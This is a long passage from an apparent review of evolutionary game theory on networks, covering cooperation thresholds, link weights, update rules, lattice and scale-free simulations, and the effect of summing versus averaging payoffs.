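With two islands, cooperation is possible in principle, but the threshold of 2,401 is too high to matter in practice. With twenty islands, the threshold is as low as on the square lattice. Scientific American's *How Can We Promote Cooperation in an Uncooperative Society?* describes the same reversal for "rich clubs", which resemble the social networks of company executives and directors. A rich club's threshold is negative, but it becomes positive when a few links, perhaps provided by a broker, connect the club to another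 one.

### How often a network can support cooperation

Allen and colleagues also examined every connected network of up to seven nodes with equal link weights. Of the six networks with four nodes, only the path has a positive threshold. The share rises to 7 of 21 with five nodes, 43 of 112 with six and 400 of 853 with seven. Wang and Su (2026) extended the count to eight nodes in *Public goods games on any population structure*. Of all 12,111 networks with three to eight nodes, 51.5% cannot support cooperation in the donation game under death-birth updating.

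Most small networks are dense for their size, which makes cooperation hard to support. Allen and colleagues used ten methods to generate 1.3 million random networks with 100 to 150 nodes, and 71% of them had a positive threshold. This percentage depends on which networks one chooses to generate, so it does not estimate how common cooperative structures are in nature.

A higher average degree generally made cooperation harder and eventually impossible. In these random networks, every positive threshold was above the average degree, but this is not true of all networks. The large cluster of stars has an average degree of about 2 and a threshold of 1.5. Knowing the degree of every node is not enough to determine the threshold, because it also depends on how the links are arranged. Some networks of six nodes have identical lists of degrees (one node with three neighbours, two with two and three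 with one) but different thresholds.

### Strong ties

The threshold depends on the weights of the links as well as their arrangement. Allen and colleagues summarize the effect of the weights with the chance that a neighbour picked by an individual would pick that individual in return, when both pick in proportion to link weight. In a large population where no node is too dominant, the threshold is 1 divided by a weighted average of this chance. If every individual has k equal links, the chance is 1/k, which gives the rule b/c > k again.

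The threshold is lower if every individual has one close partner. If each individual has four neighbours, with a link of weight W to one and links of weight 1 to the others, the threshold in a large population is (W + 3)²/(W² + 3), which is 4 for W = 1, 3 for W = 3 and 1.64 for W = 10. Close partners can make cooperation possible even on the complete graph. With 100 individuals, this happens once W exceeds 12, and at W = 100 the threshold is 4.1.

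Allen and colleagues found that networks of zebras and wild asses behave like well-mixed populations if one counts every recorded association. Networks built from the same data can promote cooperation if one gives the animals' preferred companions much more weight.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, looked for link weights that favour cooperation on any given network. They started from an approximation that ignores correlations between neighbours' strategies and gives thresholds mostly within about 5% of the exact ones. They used it to propose making each link's weight inversely proportional to the product of the degrees of the two individuals it connects, which strengthens ties between individuals with few neighbours and weakens ties between hubs.

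Changing the weights of ties lowered the approximate threshold from 7.35 to 3.68 in the friendship network of a 34-member karate club. The threshold also fell in all 13 real networks tested. Among nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 nodes, the share that could support cooperation rose from 79% to 87%. In simulations of the karate club, mutual cooperation formed most readily between members with few ties. The weights govern both whom an individual plays with and whom it copies, so these results don't show that changing only the frequency of play would lower the threshold.

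### Beyond weak selection

All these thresholds are exact or approximate results for weak selection. In *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) constructed networks that promote cooperation for any given selection strength and any given benefit-to-cost ratio above 1. Each network also works for a range of values around those it was built for. Earlier constructions needed a ratio above 1.5 under weak selection, and it was not known whether any structure could promote cooperation under medium or strong selection for ratios between 1 and 2.

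Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, notes that this result assumes death comes before birth in each update, payoffs add up over neighbours, and fitness rises exponentially with payoff. The networks also have to grow, so the result does not give one network that promotes cooperation in all conditions. It shows that strong selection does not rule out cooperation, but leaves open how a given population would fare.

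### When whole groups play

Many forms of cooperation involve more than two individuals. In a public goods game, each cooperator pays c into a common pool, a factor r multiplies the pool, and all members share it equally, including those who paid nothing. Wang and Su let every individual on a network host one such game for itself and its neighbours. Assuming weak selection, they found the critical r for death-birth, birth-death and pairwise comparison updating. In their main analysis, they averaged payoffs over games.

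The results look far more favourable than those for the donation game. Under all three rules, only the complete graphs among the 12,111 small networks fail to support cooperation. On a large star, the critical r is 4 under each rule. For many stars with their hubs joined, it falls to 2 under pairwise comparison and 4/3 under death-birth updating.

Part of this advantage comes from the game, because a contributor receives a share of its own contribution, which never happens in the donation game. On a large star, a leaf contributes 2c, with c going to its own two-member group and c to the hub's group. It gets rc/2 back from the first and almost nothing from the second. The leaf therefore gets back more than it contributes once r exceeds 4, so it no longer faces a dilemma above the value at which selection begins to favour contributing. The joined stars are better evidence for an effect of the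 network, because selection favours contributing there even though each leaf would still earn more by keeping its money.

Real networks were less favorable to cooperation. For an alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, the critical r was between about 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and on whether payoffs are averaged or summed. Groups in this network have 8.25 members on average, so a typical contributor would recover its contribution at a much lower r. Wang and Su acknowledge that evolution by copying can hold back cooperation that a calculating individual would choose.

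The familiar threshold applies again when contributors receive no return from their own contribution. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* considers groups in which a cooperator pays c and gives b to each of the other members. The condition for cooperation is then b/c > k for groups of any size, where k is the number of groups to which each individual belongs.

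### Can birth-death updating ever favour cooperation?

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* showed that birth-death updating cannot support cooperation in the donation game on any network where every node has the same total link weight. Giving nodes different numbers of neighbours doesn't obviously help, since Wang and Su found no network of three to eight nodes with equal link weights that supports cooperation under either birth-death updating or pairwise comparison.

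Chowdhury proved that, for averaged payoffs and weak selection, any network with at least six nodes and a path that visits them all can be given unequal link weights that bring the threshold as close to 1 as desired. The simplest case is a path of six nodes whose five links have weights such as 10,000, 100, 1, 100 and 10,000.

The third node sends 100 of every 101 offspring to the second node and only one to the fourth. The second node sends almost all of its offspring to the first, so it rarely replaces the third. The third node is therefore replaced about a fiftieth as often as an average node, while the first two nodes keep adopting its strategy. The fourth node is protected in the same way on the other side. The path thus behaves like two blocks of three nodes, each of which takes its strategy from its protected node.

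If one block cooperates and the other defects, the cooperating leader earns nearly b − c and the defecting leader nearly nothing. The cooperating leader therefore reproduces more often, and its offspring occasionally cross the weak middle link. Cooperators normally lose under birth-death updating because they help the neighbours they compete with. Here a leader helps almost only its own followers, and the outcome depends on its competition with the other leader, whom it hardly ever meets.

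A threshold near 1 requires enormous ratios between link weights, and as those ratios grow, the result can hold for a narrower range of selection strengths. On a path of five nodes, no choice of weights brings the threshold below 7, even if new mutants are equally likely to appear at any node. If mutants appear among newborn offspring instead, they seldom arise at the protected nodes, and the five-node path never favours cooperation. Chowdhury also proved that cooperation gains no advantage under this rule when b is no larger than c, for any weights and any strength of selection.

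## What do simulations show across games, lattices and rules when selection is strong?

The thresholds so far assume weak selection. Under strong selection, the strategies of neighbours become strongly correlated and few exact results exist, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. For more than a decade, these produced contradictory results, largely because researchers used different update rules.

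### Contradictory results in Snowdrift

In 1996, Killingback and Doebeli put the Hawk-Dove game on a lattice and, like Nowak and May four years earlier, found more cooperation than in a well-mixed population, in this case because there were fewer hawks.

In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found mostly the opposite. They studied Snowdrift games with S = 2 − T, for which a well-mixed population settles at a share of 2 − T cooperators. A lattice with eight neighbours per player raised this share when T was close to 1 but reduced it for medium and high T. A year later, Sysi-Aho and co-workers ran the same games on the same kind of lattice with best response as the update rule, and found that the lattice reduced cooperation when T was close to 1 and raised it for medium and high T.

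Hauert and Doebeli attributed their result to the payoffs of Snowdrift, which they thought kept cooperators from forming and enlarging clusters. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez doubted this in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. Nowak and May had set S to 0, the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. If Snowdrift payoffs prevented clusters, behaviour on the lattice would have to change abruptly at that boundary, yet the payoffs and equilibria change continuously there. But the studies had used different update rules, with Nowak and May, like Killingback and Doebeli, using unconditional imitation and Hauert and Doebeli using the replicator rule.

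### The same settings for every game

To separate the effects of game, network and rule, Roca and colleagues simulated every combination of them with the same settings. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gives 1,681 games. Each run started with 10,000 players, half of them cooperators placed at random. The networks were lattices of degree 4, 6 and 8. The rules were the replicator rule, the Moran-like rule, unconditional imitation, the Fermi rule, and a "multiple replicator" rule under which a player compares itself with all its neighbours at once.

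They compared each lattice with a well-mixed population and with a random graph of the same degree. Players on a random graph also keep the same few neighbours, so any difference between the lattice and the random graph must come from the spatial arrangement. The same researchers point out in *Evolutionary game theory* that the comparison with a well-mixed population is cleanest for the replicator rule, because this rule reproduces the replicator equation in a large well-mixed population. With any other rule, the modeller changes the network and the dynamics at the same time.

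The table shows how a lattice of degree 8 changed average cooperation in each game, compared with a well-mixed population.

| Rule | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replicator | Large gain | Smaller loss | Almost no change |
| Multiple replicator | Large gain | Smaller loss | Almost no change |
| Moran-like | Small gain | Little change | Almost no change |
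| Unconditional imitation | Nearly full cooperation | Gain | Clear gain |

Harmony games ended in full cooperation almost everywhere, with or without a network. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, networks notably helped cooperators only under unconditional imitation. Nowak and May's standard example, which uses that rule, is therefore a poor guide to other rules. In Stag Hunt, networks increased cooperation under every update rule in the table, an effect that had received much less attention.

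The results also settled the Snowdrift dispute. In Snowdrift, a lattice helps cooperators under unconditional imitation but harms them, on average, under the replicator rule. When the rule is held fixed, the lattice's effect does not change abruptly at the boundary with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why Stag Hunt gains and Snowdrift loses

Roca and colleagues explain the pattern by the share of cooperators around each player, which on a network can differ from the share in the whole population. In one Stag Hunt they simulated, with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting only if more than 65% of a player's partners cooperate. A well-mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators therefore ends in full defection. On a lattice with eight neighbours and the same starting share, about one player in seven has at least six cooperating neighbours, which is above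 the 65% threshold. Under the replicator rule, cooperators there survived, and their clusters grew until they filled the lattice.

In Snowdrift, cooperators also begin to gather, but defectors next to a group of cooperators then earn more than the cooperators. The cooperators copy the defectors, and the group breaks up. Hauert and Doebeli's explanation therefore holds for Snowdrift under the update rule they used, but not under every rule.

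On a regular graph, each cooperator has k neighbours and is counted once by each, so the share of cooperators among a player's neighbours, averaged over all players, equals the global share. Roca and colleagues summarize the mechanism by assuming that a lattice raises this local share above the global one. Their argument therefore works only for players in particular places, such as the edge of a cluster, where strategies change.

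### The role of the clustering coefficient

With four neighbours per player, lattices and random graphs gave similar results under every rule, but with six or eight, lattices had a much stronger effect. The clustering coefficient explains the difference. On a lattice it is zero with four neighbours, 0.4 with six (a player's neighbours form a ring, so 6 of their 15 pairs are linked) and 3/7 with eight. On a large random graph it is close to 0 for any of these degrees.

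Triangles can raise a new cooperator's payoff by giving it more cooperating neighbours. On a network without triangles, a defector that copies a cooperator usually has only that one cooperating neighbour, so it earns little. On a network with many triangles, it is also linked to some of that cooperator's neighbours, which probably cooperate too.

This explained another disagreement. Cohen and co-workers found that random networks helped cooperation as much as lattices did, and concluded that the key factor was keeping the same partners. Ifti and co-workers concluded that clustering was decisive. According to Roca and colleagues, each player had four neighbours in the lattices Cohen's group used and eight in those Ifti's group used.

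They also moved 1% of a lattice's links to random places, which shortens paths across the network but preserves most triangles. Cooperation reached nearly the same final levels, but sooner. Triangles matter only when selection is strong, since clustering does not affect the weak-selection threshold for the donation game on regular graphs.

In an independent study, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Hofmann, Chakraborty and Sycara (2011) compared seven update rules on four kinds of network, one of them with hubs, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T at 1.1 or 1.2. Copying the neighbour with the highest payoff raised cooperation on a grid with four neighbours if between 30% and 90% of players cooperated at the start. When players copied with some randomness, cooperation did not spread on the grid, whether they copied the neighbour with the highest payoff or a random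 one. This agrees with the 2008 results.

But copying the best-paid neighbour also failed on a network with a clustering coefficient of about 0.27, where the average degree was the same as on the grid. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which adding a single link raises a defector's payoff from 2.5 to 3.7. Without the link, 84% of the players end up cooperating, and with it none do. Their network was a ring with a fifth of its links moved to random places, so shortcuts exposed many cooperators inside clusters to defectors. Triangles can supply a defector with victims as well as a cooperator with helpers, and a high clustering coefficient seems to help only if clusters can also keep defectors at their edges. (The rule failed on their random networks too, but players there had about 37 neighbours or more, so the cause may have been the degree.)

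### What happens at a straight border

Under unconditional imitation, a straight border of cooperators advances in Nowak and May's game while T is below 5/3. The calculation extends to other values of S. On a lattice of degree 8, a border cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and faces three defectors, so it earns 5 + 3S. A border defector earns 3T and copies the cooperator if

5 + 3S > 3T, or T − S < 5/3.

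The whole row of defectors switches to cooperation at once, and the same comparison then applies at the new border, which is still straight. If T − S is above 5/3, the border stays where it is, protected by the cooperators behind it, who have higher payoffs. On the lattice of degree 6, the payoffs are 4 + 2S and 2T, and the limit for T − S is 2.

The border advances on the lattice of degree 8 if T − S < 5/3, a condition that covers 22% of the Prisoner's Dilemma region that Roca and colleagues sampled. In the donation game, T − S equals (b + c)/(b − c), so the condition becomes b > 4c. Under weak selection, death-birth updating would require b > 8c on a large lattice of this degree.

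Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, proposed a rule of thumb that cooperation spreads if a three-by-three block of cooperators can grow. For unconditional imitation on this lattice, the block grows under the same condition that lets cooperators advance along a straight border. Roca and colleagues confirmed the rule in this case and found that a two-by-three block is enough. A random start with one third cooperators contains about 27 two-by-three blocks of cooperators among 10,000 players, which explains why the final outcome under unconditional imitation hardly depended on the initial share of cooperators. Under the replicator rule, the outcome did depend on the initial share.

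### Why random copying breaks the advance

The calculation depends on all the border defectors switching to cooperation at the same time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.3 and S = −0.2, a border cooperator earns 4.4 and a border defector 3.9, so unconditional imitation moves the border forward by one row per step.

Under the replicator rule, the defector must first pick one of its three cooperating neighbours, and it then copies that neighbour with a probability of only 0.5/12, the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference. Its chance of converting is therefore 1.6% per step, so defectors convert one at a time. A lone convert has three cooperating and five defecting neighbours and earns 2. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours each and earn 5.2. At each step, the convert has a 6.7% chance of copying one of these two and defecting again,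 while the chance that one of them starts cooperating is only 1.7%.

Under unconditional imitation, the same convert would remain a cooperator. It would compare all its neighbours, and the one with the highest payoff, 5.6, is a cooperator behind it.

A little randomness can nevertheless help cooperation. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) let each player follow the replicator rule with probability ρ and unconditional imitation otherwise. On a lattice of degree 8 with T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, either rule alone led to full defection, but almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of intermediate values of ρ.

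In this game T − S is 1.8, so a straight border does not move under unconditional imitation. Random copying occasionally puts one cooperator in front of the border. The cooperators behind it then have six cooperating neighbours and earn 6 + 2S = 4.6, while the defectors beside it have four and earn 4T = 4.4. Defectors who follow unconditional imitation then become cooperators one after another along the row. This requires 2T − S < 3, which Roca and colleagues found to be the new boundary of cooperation when ρ is small. Replacing the replicator rule with other random rules gave similar results, as did copying a random neighbour regardless of payoff, provided players did it rarely. One therefore cannot predict the outcome of a mixed rule by interpolating between the outcomes of its two parts.

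### Bricks and stars

The borders between cooperators and defectors explain when cooperation spreads, but a few cooperators can survive even where it no longer spreads. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) classified the surviving clusters by shape. He used Nowak and May's payoffs (S = 0) and simultaneous unconditional imitation on a lattice and a random regular graph, each with 10,000 players and degree 8. He ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps for each value of T.

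| T | Cooperators on the lattice | T | Cooperators on the random graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.60 | 43% | 1.10 | about 92% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 1.15 | 64% |
| 1.67 | 0.02% | 1.45 | 19% |
| | | 1.55 to 1.95 | about 0.1% |

On the lattice, cooperation stayed high for most values of T up to 1.55. On the random graph, it began to fall at a much lower T, although both simulations used the same network size, degree and update rule. This is further evidence that clustering matters under unconditional imitation.

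Above T = 5/3, the only cooperators left on the lattice were in solid rectangles of at least three by three. These "bricks" persist but don't grow. A share of 0.02% means about two cooperators per run, and a brick has at least nine, so at most one run in four can have contained one. On the random graph, the survivors were mostly "stars", either a hub and its eight neighbours or two linked hubs and their 14 other neighbours. Each hub earns 8, so its neighbours keep copying it. Defectors outside the star earn T from the neighbour they touch, which earns only 1, so they don't copy it.

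Segovia-Martin argues that the collapse on the lattice just below T = 5/3 happens because other clusters stop growing while bricks still can, and because stray cooperators raise the payoffs of defectors beside a growing cluster. A payoff comparison supports this. Where two clusters meet, they can leave a defector in an inward corner, touching five cooperators and earning 5T. Once T exceeds 8/5, this is more than any cooperator can earn, and the neighbouring cooperators copy the defector. The sharp fall begins at about T = 8/5.

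The levels between 1.60 and 1.66 are less certain. Each run in that range still contained 60 or more unstable clusters at the last step, so the measured share may depend on when the simulation stopped.

### Updating together or one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that Nowak and May's players all changed strategy at the same moment, although real organisms and people have no common clock. They repeated one of the original simulations, starting with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 lattice of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, both types were still present in a symmetrical pattern after 217 generations. When at most one player updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

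They also tested whether delays in information could justify simultaneous updating. When players updated one at a time but reacted to out-of-date scores, cooperation returned, and longer delays led to more cooperation.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators also persist when time is continuous, when players are positioned irregularly and when winning is partly a matter of chance. In systematic simulations, Roca and colleagues found that the timing of updates made almost no difference under the replicator and multiple replicator rules, and some difference under the Moran-like rule. Under unconditional imitation, it mattered mainly in Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Huberman and Glance's game lies in this region, so their result was correct but applied to few other games.

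These comparisons cover only the two extremes. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Grilo and Correia argue that models of biological and social systems should also explore intermediate cases, in which some of the players update together. Saif and Gade (2009) studied such cases in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* and reported evidence of a first-order phase transition, an abrupt jump between two states of the population.

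### The dispute over 48 generations

Hauert's 2002 study had compared many games, two lattices and three rules, and concluded that space often promotes cooperation. Roca and colleagues rejected its results for random rules because the simulations were too short. Hauert had run each population of 51 by 51 players for 24 generations and then averaged over another 24, but they found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle.

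Hauert chose the short runs because a strategy needs about 25 generations to spread across such a lattice, so the lattice's limited size cannot yet affect the population in 24. He also warned that populations can take extremely long to settle near the transition between cooperation and defection, especially under random rules, and that his method overestimates the rarer strategy. Roca and colleagues answered that large clusters need time to fill the lattice, and that the way to detect an effect of size is to simulate larger lattices.

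Roca and colleagues were right about the length of the runs, but their study disagrees with Hauert's less than this suggests. They cite his claim that his conclusions were "almost independent of the update rule of the lattice". By this rule Hauert meant the choice between simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating, which Roca and colleagues also found to matter little. He had reported that randomness in the players' own rules brings the outcome closer to that of a well-mixed population, and that cooperators can hardly persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the most random of his three rules.

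In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) used much longer runs, letting each settle for 5,000 generations and averaging over the next 1,000. He studied games in groups of five, in which all members share what the cooperators produce. In one game of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, with the same payoffs, about 18% of players cooperated under birth-death updating, about a third under a replicator-type rule, and about 90% under death-birth updating. As under weak selection, death-birth updating supported more cooperation than birth-death updating, but some cooperators survived even under birth-death updating.

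In a Snowdrift-type game, where half of a well-mixed population cooperates, the update rule also determined whether the lattice raised or lowered cooperation. On the lattice, the share of cooperators fell to about a third under the replicator-type rule and rose substantially under the other two.

In these simulations, random rules can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only in mild versions of the game. Hauert writes that in two-player games, the net benefit of mutual cooperation generally has to be more than ten times the cost. On the S-T plane, this corresponds to S above about −0.1 and T below about 1.1, which is 1–2% of the Prisoner's Dilemma region. Roca and colleagues averaged cooperation over the whole region, so a gain confined to that corner would barely change their index.

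### Weakening selection

The Fermi rule lets selection vary gradually from strong to weak. A player copies a random neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's and β sets the strength of selection. If the neighbour earned 1 more, this probability is almost 100% with β = 10, 73% with β = 1 and 52% with β = 0.1.

Roca and colleagues ran all three values of β on the lattice of degree 8. With β = 10 the results resembled those for the replicator rule, with a large gain in cooperation in Stag Hunt and a smaller loss in Snowdrift. As β fell, the lattice had less effect, and the effect became symmetrical, in that a Stag Hunt and its mirror image in Snowdrift across the line S + T = 1 gained or lost alike.

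Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula for pairwise comparison gives the same symmetry for large regular graphs under weak selection, because the correction H depends only on the difference between S and T. In the Snowdrift game with S = 0.5, T = 1.25 and eight neighbours per player, H is 0.04, and the stable share of cooperators rises from 67% to 72%. In the mirror-image Stag Hunt, with S = −0.25 and T = 0.5, the share that cooperators need at the start falls from 33% to 28%, so the network helps them equally in both games.

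Roca and colleagues attribute the change to how clusters form. When copying is almost random, a group of cooperators with high payoffs barely influences what its neighbours do next. Its small advantage spreads through the population instead of building up locally, so the correlations that let a cluster grow under strong selection stay weak.

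## Do highly connected individuals help cooperation?

On the lattices and random graphs that Roca and colleagues compared, every player had the same number of neighbours. In most real networks, a few individuals have far more contacts than the rest. Simulations from 2005 onwards suggested that these individuals greatly help cooperation, but much of this effect depends on whether players add up their payoffs or average them over neighbours, a choice that makes little difference on a lattice.

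### Networks with hubs

The usual model of such a population is a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with degree k falls as a power of k. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed that such a network can grow when new nodes join one at a time and each links to a fixed number of existing nodes, favouring those that already have many links. The oldest nodes become hubs, and the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as 1/k³. If each new node adds two links, the average degree is four, but half of the nodes have only two neighbours and about 6 in 10,000 have a hundred or more.

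In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco ran the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift on Barabási–Albert networks and found that cooperators dominated for all the payoffs they tried. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) extended the test to the S-T plane. Its simulations started with 10,000 players, half of them cooperators, and used the replicator rule with payoffs summed over neighbours. All the networks except the complete graph had an average degree of four. The outcomes after 10,000 generations were as follows.

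| Network | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete graph | Defectors win if S < T − 1 | Both types coexist | Defectors win |
| Degrees vary a little | Cooperators resist even if S < T − 1 | Defectors prevail only at high T | Some cooperators survive |
| Scale-free, links shuffled | Cooperators survive even if S < T − 1 | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive in more games |
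| Scale-free, as grown | Cooperators eliminate defectors where the two coexisted after shuffling | Cooperators eliminate defectors at every T | Cooperators survive at more negative S |

Cooperation rose as degrees became more unequal. The two scale-free networks have the same degrees, so the difference in cooperation between them must come from who is linked to whom. In a network grown by Barabási and Albert's method, the oldest nodes have the most links and also tend to link to each other. Shuffling the links removes this tendency.

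### Why a cooperating hub holds its place

Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours with no other links, half of them cooperators, and the game has T = 1.5 and S = 0. A defecting hub earns 37.5 and a cooperating hub earns 25, while no neighbour earns more than 1.5. Neighbours therefore copy the hub, whichever strategy it has. At first the defecting hub spreads its strategy faster. Under the replicator rule, each of its cooperating neighbours has a 50% chance of switching each generation, compared with 31% for each defecting neighbour of the cooperating hub.

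A defecting hub's payoff falls by 1.5 each time one of its 50 neighbours starts defecting, and reaches zero once they all defect, while a cooperating hub's payoff rises by 1 with each neighbour that starts cooperating, up to 50.

If the ruined defecting hub is linked to two cooperating hubs that earn 50 each, it gets 3 from them. When it compares itself with one of them, it has a 60% chance of copying that hub. As a cooperator it earns 2, slightly more than the 1.5 that each of its defecting neighbours earns from it, so they begin to copy it, and each one that does raises the hub's payoff. With a link to only one cooperating hub, it would earn 1, and no neighbour would copy it. This is why links between hubs matter, and it fits the drop in cooperation when Santos and colleagues shuffled the links.

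*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) reports the same sequence in a simulation, also with T = 1.5 and S = 0. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation after about 16,000 steps, with each player getting one chance to update per step on average. The share of cooperators then jumped as the hub's neighbours followed it.

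The mechanism by which hubs help cooperation needs neighbours who copy high earners, and hubs did not raise cooperation in a 2012 experiment where people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. The effect also depends on the update rule. Santos and colleagues reported that their results held for other rules in which a player copies one random neighbour only if that neighbour did better, but these rules do not include unconditional imitation. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca and colleagues found that unequal degrees help cooperation mainly in Snowdrift, and that in Stag Hunt the effect reverses under unconditional imitation.

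### Summed or averaged payoffs

On a regular graph, averaging payoffs over neighbors divides everyone's payoff by the same number, which at most weakens selection. On a scale-free network, it removes the high payoffs that hubs get from having many neighbors.

Wu, Xu and Wang (2005), in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, tested three update rules with averaged payoffs. They used Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players with an average degree of four, set S to 0 and varied T from 1 to 2. Under unconditional imitation, cooperation fell quickly as T rose and stayed low over a wide range of T. Under the replicator rule, almost no cooperators remained above T = 1.4. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators died out above a threshold value of T, which was lower when copying was noisier. Results under each rule were broadly similar on random graphs where every player had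 four neighbours. When Wu and colleagues went back to summed payoffs under the replicator rule, cooperators dominated again.

They concluded that the outcome depends strongly on the dynamics of the game. Their results suggest, more specifically, that it depends on whether payoffs are averaged or summed. All three update rules failed to support cooperation when payoffs were averaged, and summing them restored cooperation in the one test that tried it.

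Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from summing payoffs to averaging them by comparing players on αP + (1 − α)P/k, where P is a player's total payoff and k is its degree. Setting α = 1 gives the sum, and α = 0 gives the average. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell. At α = 1 cooperators dominated for every T between 1 and 2, but at α = 0 they were practically extinct above T = 1.2.

Cooperators still held most of the hubs at values of α close to 0. Even a small α gives hubs an advantage. At α = 0.1, the formula multiplies the average payoff of a hub with 50 neighbours by 5.9 and that of a player with two neighbours by 1.1. Strategies kept spreading from players with many links to players with few, and the direction reversed only at α = 0. But as α approached 0, hubs kept a strategy for less time. Defectors replaced cooperators on hubs more often, so cooperating hubs had less time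 to spread cooperation.

### A star, calculated both ways

Consider a star with one hub and 100 leaves, half of them cooperators, in a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Hub's strategy | Hub's payoff, summed | Hub's payoff, averaged | Payoff of a leaf with the other strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 150 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Defect | 250 | 2.5 | −1 |

With averaged payoffs, a cooperating hub earns at most b − c = 4, even if every leaf cooperates, while a defecting leaf attached to it earns b = 5. A defecting hub earns at least 0, while its cooperating leaves earn −c = −1. The defector therefore earns more in both cases, and raising b does not change this.

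With summed payoffs, a cooperating hub has a higher payoff than its defecting leaves once 22 of the 100 leaves cooperate. A defecting hub also has a higher payoff than its cooperating leaves, but its lead shrinks with every leaf it converts, while the cooperating hub's lead grows.

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, calculated when pairwise comparison favours cooperation under weak selection. On a large star, it does so if b/c > 3 when players sum their payoffs, but never when they average them. On a large regular graph, it does not favour cooperation either way, so in this comparison a hub helps cooperation only when payoffs are summed.

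Under death-birth updating, however, cooperation fails on a star even when payoffs are summed. Only the leaves' payoffs affect the outcome under this rule, and each leaf has one link, so its total payoff equals its average. Summing helps only if the update rule depends on the hub's own payoff.

Even if the game has no effect on fitness, hubs have an advantage under death-birth updating and a disadvantage under birth-death updating. On a path of three nodes, for example, the middle individual's offspring fill the empty place in two thirds of death-birth steps, and each end individual's offspring do so in one sixth. Under birth-death updating, offspring replace the middle individual in two thirds of the steps and each end individual in one sixth.

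Maciejewski and colleagues prefer summing payoffs to averaging them when comparing networks, because averaging makes players in different positions play different games. In the example, a cooperating leaf gives up 1 to raise the hub's average payoff by 0.05, while a cooperating hub gives up 0.01 per leaf and gives each leaf 5. But summing assumes that a hub has time to play with all its neighbours before anybody updates. Maciejewski and colleagues therefore simulated populations in which each event was either one game between two neighbours or one strategy update, and a player's total payoff was reset to zero when it copied another player.

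Scale-free networks supported more cooperation than lattices when updates were frequent compared with games, and did best at about three updates per game. When games greatly outnumbered updates, cooperation was nearly the same on both kinds of network. Some players on the lattice then happened to play more often, built up high total payoffs and rarely switched strategy, so their payoffs grew further. These players came to act like hubs, although they had no more neighbours than anyone else.

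Summing payoffs also affects how to measure success. In a star full of cooperators, the hub earns so much that leaves almost always copy it and it almost never copies them. If mutants arise through copying errors, nearly all of them appear on leaves. Defectors then arise about twice as often among cooperators as cooperators do among defectors, and a comparison of fixation probabilities has to account for this difference.

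### A cost for every link

Contacts take time and effort to maintain. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) subtracts h per neighbour from every player's payoff in each generation, whatever its strategy. With S = 0, a cooperator with k neighbours, a share x of whom cooperate, has a total payoff of k(x − h). If h is larger than x, each additional link lowers this total.

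On a regular graph, every player pays the same cost, so it changes nothing. Masuda tested the cost's effect when degrees are unequal by comparing scale-free networks with random regular graphs, both with 5,000 players and an average degree of eight.

| Cost per link (h) | Where scale-free networks had more cooperators |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 0.24 | Over a wide range of T, as in the earlier studies |
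| 0.3 | T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

From about h = 0.24 upwards, hubs earned less than players with few links and copied them instead of being copied. Above about h = 2, cooperators still made up nearly half of the population after 5,000 generations, whatever the value of T. This was because the population changed slowly. Half had cooperated at the start, and players with few links kept their initial strategies, sometimes for 300,000 generations or more.

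The link cost is one case of a general problem. On a regular graph, adding the same amount to every payoff makes no difference under most update rules, so S and T are enough to describe a game. On a network with unequal degrees, the added amount counts once per link, so it favours hubs if positive and harms them if negative. Setting the payoff for mutual defection to 0, as most of these studies do, can therefore affect the results. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) tests a third way of aggregating payoffs, which raised cooperation on scale-free networks, but by less than summing did.

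### One cooperator or half the population

Santos and colleagues started with half the players cooperating. Starting with a single cooperator and calculating its chance of taking over can give the opposite result. Under weak selection, static networks with unequal degrees generally need a higher benefit-to-cost ratio than random regular graphs for that chance to exceed 1/N.

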